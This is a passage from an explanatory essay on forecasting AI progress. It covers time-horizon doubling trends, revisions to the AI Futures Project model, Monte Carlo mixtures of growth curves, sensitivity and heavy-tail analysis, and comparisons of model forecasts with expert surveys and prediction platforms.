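| 0.85 | 24 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 37 |
| 0.95 | 36 | 51 |
| 1 | 45 | 73 |
| 1.1 | 71 | 168 |

Raising d from 0.9 to 1 adds 16 months to the forecast at the lower threshold and three years at the higher one, where the factor compounds over six more doublings. A forecaster who is unsure about the threshold is therefore also unsure about how much d matters.

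This sensitivity is one reason Thomas Kwa built his smaller model. In METR's note, he reports that changing d alone, one of 33 parameters, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He admires the attempt to represent AI development in detail, but warns that a complex model can overfit and is harder to understand. He suspects that the time horizon is too loosely defined to estimate d precisely.

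Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, tried the smaller change of replacing his preferred superexponential curve with an exponential one and keeping his other inputs. This delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the horizon also doubles every four months, as it had recently, the automated coder arrives in 2030, which removes most of that delay.

He doubts that his other inputs should stay the same, though. The threshold is a guess about what a very long horizon means, and someone who rejects superexponential growth would probably guess differently. Changing one input at a time shows how sensitive the model is to it, but the resulting date may come from a combination of inputs that nobody believes.

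Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate from measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers, taken every six months for several years. He would then not have to guess what time horizon an AI needs to count as an automated coder. Those measurements do not exist, so he still uses METR's time-horizon series, though he says relying on it so heavily makes him nervous.

### How the medians moved

The forecasts for a superhuman coder changed several times in 2025. The table uses Lifland's inputs and the time-horizon method up to the point when the new model replaced that method.

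| Version | Superhuman coder | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 | First publication |
| May 2025 | February 2029 | Research gets harder as software improves |
| May 2025, with the bug fixed | November 2029 | Smaller speedups before full automation |
| December 2025 | December 2031 | New model |

The last date comes from a single run with every input set to its median, while the others are medians of many runs. Single runs of the old model gave January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth, so the new date is about three to five years later.

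The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the five-year difference to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder to find. Another year comes from slower expected growth in compute and staff, and another from including the compute that researchers need for experiments. Changes to other inputs, mostly those for the time horizon, account for the remaining year.

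Only about 0.6 years of the five-year revision came from METR's 80% horizons growing more slowly than the authors had expected. The rest came mostly from changes to equations and judgements that they could have made in April. This is a reason not to treat the original 80% interval as a full account of the uncertainty, since it came from varying the model's inputs and most of the revision came from changing its structure. The interval's upper end of 2039 did cover the new date, but the authors reached that date with a different model.

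In April 2026 the authors moved their medians earlier again, this time because of both new data and revised judgements.

They have also compared the scenario with actual events, first estimating progress at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* and later at about 75%. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, the coder would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. At 75%, it would arrive after 31 months, around November 2027.

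This calculation is probably too generous to the scenario. Most of the scenario's acceleration comes late, when AI systems do much of the research, while the grades cover the early part, when human researchers still did most of it. A forecast can be nearly right about 2025 and 2026 because those years resemble an ordinary trend, and still be badly wrong about the feedback it predicts will follow.

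### Checking any model of this kind

The same checks work on other forecasting models, and most of them need only the published inputs and a spreadsheet.

- Vary the starting point. Halve the present level, keep everything else fixed, and see how far the date moves. On an exponential, it should move by one doubling time. If it hardly moves, find out which inputs are fixing the date and look for the evidence behind them.
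- Switch off each assumption separately, and then switch off related ones together. When titotal compared Lifland's second method with and without AI's help in research, the median was four years later without it, but the most likely year was about the same. Someone who looked only at the peak of the chart would have concluded that the assumption was harmless.
- Plot the model against the past, including quantities that nobody measured directly. A research speedup below 1 is impossible to miss on a chart and easy to miss in 300 lines of code. A good match is weaker evidence, especially if the modeller adjusted the curve after seeing the data.
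- Mark each input as measured, calculated from measurements or guessed, and check that the code really uses the measured ones. Then replace the guesses with those of another informed person. In the April 2025 model, replacing Lifland's estimates with FutureSearch's moved the second method's median from 2028 to 2032, without any new data or any change to the equations.

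## Putting probabilities on the assumptions

Replacing one forecaster's inputs with another's shows how far a forecast date can move, but not how likely each date is. To estimate that, a forecaster has to assign probabilities to the numbers in each curve and to the curves themselves.

Monte Carlo simulation is the standard way to handle uncertainty in a curve's numbers. The forecaster gives each uncertain number a probability distribution, then runs the calculation thousands of times. Each run draws one value at random from each distribution and calculates when the curve reaches the threshold. The share of runs in which it does so by a given date is that curve's probability for the date. After doing this for every curve on the list, the forecaster averages the curves' probabilities, weighting each curve by the probability that it is the right one. This weighted average is called a mixture.

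### A mixture of three curves

Suppose a forecaster asks whether a 12-hour time horizon will reach 250,000 hours, or 125 working years, within 48 months. The forecaster allows for three curves: an exponential, a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and a curve that levels off below 250,000 hours. The forecaster gives the doubling time a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve) with a median of 4 months and a standard deviation of 0.25 on the log scale. On the accelerating curve, this distribution applies to the length of the first doubling.

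About two-thirds of draws then give a doubling time between 3.1 and 5.1 months, and 95% give one between 2.5 and 6.5 months. METR's range for the data since 2023, 107 to 161 days (about 3.5 to 5.3 months), is much narrower than the 95% range. The 95% range also includes the doubling times of 89 and 196 days (about 2.9 and 6.4 months) that METR found with other starting years.

This case is simple enough to solve without a simulation. The horizon has to double 14.35 times. On the exponential, it does so in time if the doubling time is below 48 ÷ 14.35 = 3.35 months. That is 0.71 standard deviations below the median on the log scale, and 24% of draws are lower. On the accelerating curve, all the doublings together take only 7.79 times as long as the first, so any first doubling shorter than 6.16 months is fast enough, and 96% of draws are. The plateau never gets there. With weights of 50%,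 30% and 20%, the mixture gives

0.5 × 24% + 0.3 × 96% + 0.2 × 0% = 41%

A simulation with 10,000 runs would give a result within about one percentage point of this. More runs would reduce that error but wouldn't correct a bad distribution or a bad weight.

None of the three curves gives a probability near 41%. One gives almost 0% and another almost 100%, so much of the uncertainty is about which curve is right.

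### Where the weights come from

The most formal source of probabilities is the fit to past data. In Bayesian model averaging, the forecaster starts with a weight for each curve, multiplies it by the probability that the curve gave to the data, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This works well when some curves fit the data much better than others. When they score nearly alike, as Moss's four trajectories did, the new weights stay close to the starting weights, which come from a source other than the fit.

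New data can take a long time to distinguish the curves. After 12 months, the exponential in the example predicts a horizon of 96 hours, and the accelerating curve predicts 125 hours. Suppose METR then measures 125 hours, with its usual error of a factor of two either way. If the plateau is so high that the curve leading to it still looks like the exponential, the accelerating curve's weight rises only from 30% to 36%. This calculation treats the doubling time as known. Allowing for uncertainty in it would make the change even smaller.

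A forecaster could also base the weights on held-out error, for example by making each curve's weight inversely proportional to its squared error. If one of two curves has a 10% larger error, it gets 45% and the other gets 55%. However, the main test in Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves measured error six months ahead, and the forecast here is for 48 months ahead.

Theory can help set a curve's weight if it ties the choice of curve to a question people can argue about. Ge and colleagues think the future of the trend depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning models arrives. Someone who agrees, and thinks there is a 20% chance that none arrives in time, has a reason to give the plateau a weight of 20%. The number is still a guess, but people who dispute it know they are disagreeing about the chance of a breakthrough.

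Many weights are personal judgements. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project uses three methods to estimate how capable an AI has to be to count as an automated coder. The methods are based on time horizons, the leading AI company's revenue, and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up that company's programmers. Each author gives the three methods weights, and the model mixes the results. Uplift gets the most weight, partly because its threshold is clearer.

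The project's simplest version of the uplift method, which assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, shows why that matters. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Using the full model's threshold of 32 instead of 20 adds only three and a half months. With time horizons, forecasters have disagreed about the threshold by a factor of more than a hundred, which is about seven doublings. This is a good reason to prefer uplift, though the authors acknowledge that time horizons are easier to measure. Their present uplift figure relies on what Anthropic's employees say about their own productivity.

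### If the right curve is not on the list

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the listed curves is true. The weights always add up to 100%, so if every curve is wrong, the least bad one can end up with nearly all the weight. More data makes this worse by making that curve look more certain. A curve that nobody listed gets zero weight regardless of the data. For instance, none of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off, so averaging them would rule out a plateau.

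One remedy is to reserve some weight for "none of these". If the forecaster in the example reserves 15% and scales down the other weights, the listed curves contribute 35 percentage points. The missing curve could add 0 to 15 points, so the answer becomes a range from 35% to 50%. The range is awkward to use, but it shows how much of the answer comes from the list.

The result also depends on how the forecasts are averaged. An older literature review by Epoch AI combined model-based forecasts of transformative AI by averaging their probabilities, and judgement-based forecasts by taking the geometric average of their odds. If the plateau is left out of the example and the other two weights are kept in proportion, averaging probabilities gives 51% and averaging odds gives 61%. If the plateau is included, averaging odds gives zero, because a single forecast of 0% makes the geometric average zero.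 The ordinary average of probabilities is correct for curves that exclude one another, because it follows directly from treating each weight as the probability that its curve is true.

### Which inputs matter most

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when the inputs do. The simplest version changes one input and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Exponential | Accelerating curve | Mixture |
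|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 96% | 41% |
| Half the spread in doubling time (0.125) | 8% | Over 99% | 34% |
| Twice the spread (0.5) | 36% | 81% | 42% |
| Median doubling time of 3 months | 67% | Over 99% | 63% |
| Median doubling time of 5 months | 5% | 80% | 27% |
| Each doubling 5% shorter, not 10% | 24% | 71% | 33% |
| Weights of 30%, 50% and 20% | 24% | 96% | 55% |
| Weights of 70%, 10% and 20% | 24% | 96% | 26% |
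| Weights of 50%, 10% and 40% | 24% | 96% | 21% |

The weights affect the mixture much more than the spread does, so refining the error bars on the doubling time would barely change the answer. Quadrupling the spread, from half its assumed value to twice that value, moves the mixture by only 8 points, while moving 20 points of weight between the exponential and the accelerating curve changes it by 14. The spread has little effect because a wider distribution pulls both probabilities towards 50%, raising the exponential's and lowering the accelerating curve's, and these changes partly cancel in the mixture.

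Lowering the median doubling time from 4 months to 3, however, raises the mixture by 23 points, more than either shift of weight between the two growing curves. METR's three starting years gave doubling times from 2.9 to 6.4 months, so the choice of data period can matter as much as the choice of curve.

Changing one input at a time can mislead, because the combined effect isn't always the sum of the separate ones. A median doubling time of 3 months adds 23 points and weights of 30%, 50% and 20% add 14, which would bring the total to 78%. Making both changes gives 70%, because when doublings are fast the exponential usually reaches the target too, so it matters less which of the two curves is right.

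Thomas Kwa partly avoids this problem in METR's eight-parameter model of AI research. He fixes one parameter at a series of values, draws all the others at random each time, and plots the median date. Each point therefore reflects many combinations of the other inputs instead of a single set of central values. His ranges are still judgements, and he notes that David Rein would start the range for the slowness of automation at 2.1 instead of 1.5. His distributions are also triangular, with the probability falling in a straight line from a peak to zero at each end of the range, so no run uses a value outside it.

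### Inputs that move together

A simulation usually draws each input independently, but the inputs are often related. Ignoring this usually makes the spread of dates too narrow.

In the earlier example, the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 12 in a year. At that pace it reaches a working month 12.7 months after the second reading. If the second reading should have been 30% lower, the forecast starts from a lower level and the doubling time lengthens from 3.3 months to 3.9. Correcting only the level adds 1.7 months to the forecast, and correcting only the doubling time adds 2.1. But the same mistake caused both errors, and correcting them together adds 4.1 months. Drawing the level and doubling time independently would often pair a low level with a short doubling time, and the two errors would partly cancel.

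The same thing happens with the causes of progress. Genewein and colleagues warn that uncertainty compounds across their three growth factors for effective compute. Suppose the yearly growth multipliers for investment and software each have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the natural log scale. If they vary independently, their combined multiplier has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 2.0 of the central estimate. If they rise and fall together, perhaps because investment also pays for the experiments that improve software, that factor is 2.7. Over four years of growth at a constant rate, the two factors become 16 and 52.

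The best fix is to draw the linked inputs together. If a forecaster estimates them from data, each run can refit the whole model to a random resample of that data, which preserves any link between the estimates. Kwa uses a simpler method for the returns to labour and compute, drawing their total and labour's share of it, then calculating each return from those two numbers. A run with a high return to labour therefore tends to have a lower return to compute.

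The doubling time also depends on the curve. When both are fitted to the same record, an accelerating curve usually has a shorter doubling time at the end of the record than an exponential. If the example uses a median doubling time of 3.5 months for the accelerating curve and 4.5 months for the exponential, the mixture's probability falls from 41% to 36%. The probability under the accelerating curve was already close to 100%, so it rises only a little, while the probability under the exponential falls by half.

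### Why stated ranges are too narrow

Most stated ranges leave out uncertainty about some of the choices made before calculating them. *Think Fast (2026)*, which measures the time horizons of AI models answering without step-by-step reasoning, gives a doubling time of 373 days, with a 95% range of 167 to 691. The range comes from refitting the trend to resampled data, and replacing the assumed distribution of errors in task times barely changes it. But when the fit includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, the doubling time depends on the shortest horizon the analyst allows, and the paper concludes that this choice determines the slope. Leaving both models out removes the dependence, but that is another choice whose uncertainty the range does not include.

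Structure omitted from a model can matter even more. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model, the forecast date shifted by three to five years, and the factor d can move the new date further.

Agreement between models can also make forecasters overconfident. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress? (2017)* compares forecasts of technology costs based on time (Moore's law) with forecasts based on cumulative production (Wright's law). In the vast majority of cases, the two were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Averaging two forecasts with equally large errors reduces the typical error by 29% if the errors are uncorrelated, but by less than 3% if their correlation is 0.9.

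The AI Futures Project finds that its three methods give similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo calls the methods independent and takes the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident. However, all three use the same model and the same projections of compute and staff, and the same people chose their inputs. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, with one exception, and admit that they could still have leaned towards their existing views. The agreement is evidence that the estimated threshold for an automated coder does not depend much on the method used, but it does little to rule out errors in the parts that the methods share.

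The direct way to test whether ranges are too narrow is to count how often the true value falls outside them. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to count, but other technologies have long records.

### How errors grew for past technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested trend extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each possible past date, they estimated the trend from the previous few years, used it to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

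They describe the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the shock left it. In an ordinary trend line with random scatter, by contrast, a bad year has no effect on later years. If K is the typical size of a shock, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, then

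average squared error ÷ K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the last bracket, τ, comes from future shocks. Each year adds one, and the squared sizes of independent shocks add up. The second term comes from the error in the estimated trend. An average of m changes has a squared error of K²/m, and forecasting τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ and its square by τ². The two terms are equal when τ = m, and the second is larger when the forecast extends further than that. The factor in front accounts for K also being an estimate, and the formula requires m to be greater than 3.

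The test covered 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with τ as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that persist, so that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. They matched the errors well by letting 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change, but they chose that figure to fit the errors, so it is less certain than the match suggests. Estimating it directly from the cost series gave about 25%, though the series were short.

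Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors fell as m rose from 4 to 16, the largest value they reported in full, which suggests that older years were worth including. But they kept only technologies whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies those would be, so someone extrapolating a promising trend would probably have made larger errors.

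### The same test on an AI series

The record ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or 3.5 points a quarter. In Epoch AI's table, it rose by 6.0 points between o1-mini in September and o1 in December, then by 2.0 points by the end of March 2025. These rises differ from the quarterly average by 2.5 and 1.5 points, so 2 points is a plausible guess for a typical quarterly shock. Two years of data give eight quarterly changes. The next table gives the typical error, in ECI points, for three views of the shocks.

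| Forecast reach | Scatter around a fixed line | Random walk | Random walk, 63% of each shock carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 years | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 years | 7 | 16 | 22 |

The first column also assumes 2 points of scatter, so the difference comes almost entirely from whether shocks last. The trend predicts a rise of 56 points over four years. An error of 22 points equals 19 months of progress at the current rate, or more than four doublings of the time horizon by the five-point rule of thumb. The usual error bars from a straight-line fit would show less than a third of that error.

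These numbers are rough. Farmer and Lafond studied yearly costs, and the 63% may not apply to quarterly scores on an index of ability. Their formula for persistent shocks is only approximate with so few observations. Part of the movement in the ECI is measurement error, which does not carry over into later scores, and that would make the last two columns too large. The 90% range for o1-mini, for example, is 5 points wide. But Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, and AI is improving very quickly, which could make the columns too small.

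Starting in September 2024 also means choosing the period after seeing the break. The formula assumes one underlying growth rate, so it gives no probability to a lasting acceleration or a plateau. The 53 technologies did change trend, and their errors include the effects of those changes. The table is therefore a useful lower bound for the spread around one curve, but it doesn't replace the mixture.

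### When the average date is infinite

The infinite expected wait that Li and colleagues found for fully automated AI research comes from a much longer tail than a bell curve has. To see why, write ε for λ − β, the power of software quality that sets the growth rate. If ε is positive, growth becomes infinite after

T = 1 ÷ (ε × g)

where g is today's growth rate. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, g is 0.154 a month. An ε of 0.39 gives 17 months, 0.1 gives 65 months, and 0.01 gives 54 years.

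Now suppose the forecaster is certain ε is positive but can't rule out values close to zero. The wait is longer than t only if ε is between zero and 1 ÷ (g × t). When t is large, this range is narrow, and the chance that ε lies in it is roughly proportional to its width. Doubling t therefore roughly halves the probability of waiting longer than t. If the wait followed a bell curve, that probability would fall far faster.

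As an illustration, Li and colleagues use a lognormal distribution for the returns ratio, λ/β, that matches one published 90% range, 0.727 to 2.094. It gives a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1, which makes ε positive. In those cases, the median wait for infinite growth is 17.3 months, but 15% of waits are longer than five years and 7.4% are longer than ten. When t is large, the probability of waiting longer than t months is about 8.67 ÷ t. Waits between 10 and 20 years therefore add about 6 months to the average. Waits between 20 and 40 years are half as likely but twice as long, so they add another 6 months, as does each further doubling. The average wait is therefore infinite, even though infinite growth is certain in every one of these cases.

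This is easy to miss in a simulation, because the average of any finite number of runs is finite. But the average never settles as runs are added. In this example, it tends to rise by about 20 months with every tenfold increase in the number of runs. The long tail comes from uncertainty about ε. If ε is known and only the timing of discoveries is random, long waits become exponentially rare and the average is finite.

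The median is much more stable, but a forecaster has to say which cases it covers. The median of 17.3 months excludes the 26% of cases in which growth never becomes infinite. Counting those cases as infinite waits raises the median to about 27 months.

The three-curve example has the same problem, since 20% of its runs plateau and never arrive. The mean of the runs that do arrive is 49 months, while the median of all runs is 54 months and the 80th percentile is "never". Dropping the plateau runs makes the forecast earlier because it removes the slowest cases. The tail can be long even when every date is finite. In Epoch AI's older review, the weighted average of model-based forecasts had a median of 2089 and an upper date of 3022.

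The mean is also unreliable for forecasting the level on a fixed date. On the plain exponential in the example, the median horizon after 48 months is about 49,000 hours, and two-thirds of draws fall between 7,800 and 520,000. The mean is infinite, because the lognormal distribution allows a tiny chance of extremely short doubling times, and the horizon grows extremely fast as the doubling time shrinks. Similarly, Farmer and Lafond forecast the median cost instead of the mean because uncertainty about the trend makes the mean grow without limit as the forecast reaches further ahead.

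Genewein and colleagues go further and warn that with exponential or hyperbolic growth, even a median may be of little use for decisions. In the three-curve example, moving 20 points of weight from the exponential to the accelerating curve brings the median forward from 54 months to 44. If the plateau has more than 50% of the weight, there is no median date, although the chance of arrival within 48 months could still be well above 40%.

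## Setting models against human judgement

Choosing the weights in a mixture of curves takes judgement, so a forecaster could skip the curves and ask informed people for the date, as many groups do. The answers tend to be later than the dates from models, and they depend heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it.

### Surveys, panels and platforms

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). For each milestone, respondents each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and reported the year when the average passed 50%. That year is usually called the survey's median, although it may not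 match any respondent's answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, since June 2025. Its members are AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen mainly for their accuracy in earlier tournaments on world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three rounds, participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and together wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

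Prediction platforms let forecasters post probabilities, revise them as news arrives and receive a score once the answer is known. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that the platform has collected 3.2 million predictions on 22,000 questions over 12 years.

These records show that some people are much better at forecasting than others. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study led by Barbara Mellers, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. But 300 days is short compared with the span of most AI forecasts, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cautions that skill at forecasting near-term current events may not carry over to distant and radically new ones.

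### How wording moves the median

Grace and colleagues asked about complete automation in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answer was 2047. Others estimated when machines could meet the same standard in every occupation, and their combined answer was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same, yet they are 69 years apart. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years.

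The questions also differed in other ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected machines to take over late. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought more obstacles to mind. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues do not know which difference matters most.

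Asking for a date instead of a probability also changes the answer. For the question about tasks, half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance would reach 50%, and half gave the chance by fixed dates. The fitted medians were 17 and 34 years, respectively. The raw answers in Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, show that the curve fitting did not cause the gap. The typical respondent asked for a date said 20 years, while the typical respondent asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%, and gave 50% only for 40 years. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

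The headline date also depends on how the answers are analysed. Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations, took the median of people's probabilities instead of the mean, and got a 50% date of 2073. The same survey can support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. He recommends against reporting any single year, partly because respondents disagree so much. The middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

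One of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions had a different problem, because it asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. Someone who is certain of slow progress, but expects a fifth of the panel to choose moderate, should answer 20% for moderate even though they see no chance of it. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank the institute for revising its report after an error over this framing.

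Different people also give very different answers to the same question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people can by 2030. AI Impacts used the same definition in its survey and got a date 17 years later. AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, so many respondents probably already expected fast progress.

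### How much of the gap comes from the milestone

The panel's 2026 forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about two decades later than the dates models give for automated coding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

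Those dates assume that AGI arrives by 2100, so they are earlier than the unconditional dates would be. If the chance of AGI by 2100 is 80%, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation gives an overall median of about 2057.

In contrast, the AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs predicts an automated coder in late 2030. An automated coder is a lower bar than AGI, but the model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, arrives within three years of the automated coder, and Lifland raises this to 60%. Even if AGI came five years after the automated coder, it would arrive in late 2035. The different milestones then explain about five years of the 19-year gap between late 2030 and 2050, and different expectations explain most of the other 14. The panel's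 conditions about cost, commercial release and agreement among panellists could explain some of the rest. Using 2057 instead of 2050 would add seven years of disagreement.

The panel also answered a question about METR's own measure, which removes the problem of comparing milestones. On 20 April 2026 the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast that it would reach 8 hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. Reaching 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings. At METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach 8 hours in September 2027, and at one every four months, in February 2027. The median expert's date is more than two years later than the slower trend's.

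The experts' forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, exactly what a seven-month doubling time gives. If the horizon then takes until at least January 2030 to reach 8 hours, each doubling takes at least 29 months. The experts may have had a reason to expect such a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered the second question more cautiously. The medians could also come from different people. A growth model would have exposed the inconsistency, because the same set of numbers has to produce both answers.

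Some human forecasts are no later than the models' dates. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cited a combination of forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, another prediction platform, that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. This combined forecast and the panel's use different definitions, so the 20-year gap between their dates again reflects both different milestones and different expectations.

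### What the models got right

METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, so it can now be compared with more than a year of results. Extending it from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, gives a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours for November 2025, 5.1 hours for April 2026 and 8.4 hours for September 2026. The best systems released in those months had horizons of 4.8 hours, at least 16 hours and about 40 hours, though the last is a second-hand figure for Astra.

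The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of at least three after one year, and its September level was about 16 months behind. It was still much better than assuming no change, which would have been wrong by a factor of ten after one year. Changes to METR's tasks explain some of the error, but probably not most of it.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested a more elaborate approach. They compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores, using 38 language models. Two of the methods predict a score directly from a model's release date or training compute. The other four first predict the model's general ability, then convert it into a benchmark score. With release date as the input, the two steps are

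ability = c × date + d

benchmark score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × ability + b))

The second formula is an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100%. One measure of ability is the first principal component of several benchmarks, a single number that captures most of the differences between models. The other is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers.

The most accurate method on held-out data used a model's release date to predict the principal component, then used that to predict the benchmark score. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.5 when the Chatbot Arena rating replaced the principal component and 12.5 when the score was predicted directly from the date. Pimpale and colleagues used the rating for their published forecasts because nearly all leading models have one. Some of their test periods were only two months long, so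 the tests provided little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

Those forecasts were for January 2026, and the 421 people in the AI Digest survey had predicted scores on the same three benchmarks for the end of 2025. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems, and Cybench consists of tasks from cybersecurity competitions. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert. The model's lower forecasts assume a simple agent set-up, and its higher ones also draw on the best public results.

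| Benchmark | Model, simple set-up | Model, best public results | Median of 421 people | Actual, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The model's higher forecasts are the fairer comparison, since the actual figures are the best reported scores. They were slightly more accurate than the crowd's forecasts on the first two benchmarks, although neither did well on Cybench. On RE-Bench, the crowd was almost exactly right and the model's forecast was far too low. The model forecast a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date fell inside that range, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the range spans nearly eight years.

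Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts could be too low, because almost all of their data came from before reasoning models. Many people with high forecasts for RE-Bench cited the new models. They thought reasoning models would do especially well on these tasks because the tasks give quick feedback. Human judgement was useful here because people could account for a change that had barely appeared in the data.

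### What the people got right

The longest record of human forecasts about AI comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about results on AI benchmarks or competitions. The next table gives the probabilities that the experts and the superforecasters had assigned to the actual outcomes.

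| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. The superforecasters were not pessimistic about all technology, since they expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and it cost $7.50. The experts expected $3.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

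Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend either. This supports using growth curves, though the rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-changing quantities or about unlikely events that did not happen.

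The institute's newer panel has made similar mistakes. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the 2026 forecast was clearly too low. But a reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

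The panel's forecast for METR's 80% horizon looked too low even sooner. All three groups expected it to be between 3 and 3.5 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median year-end forecast.

Forecasting itself may be another example. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the panel's median dates for AI beating a 2024 superforecaster baseline as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The Hindustan Times reports that by July 2026 an analysis by the institute suggested AI had reached parity with superforecasters on a changing set of questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters still beat a team of the ten best AI systems on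 Metaculus, but by only 0.26 points a question, well within the range of chance. AI may not yet have beaten the panel's baseline, since parity is not a win, but the experts' and public's dates look late.

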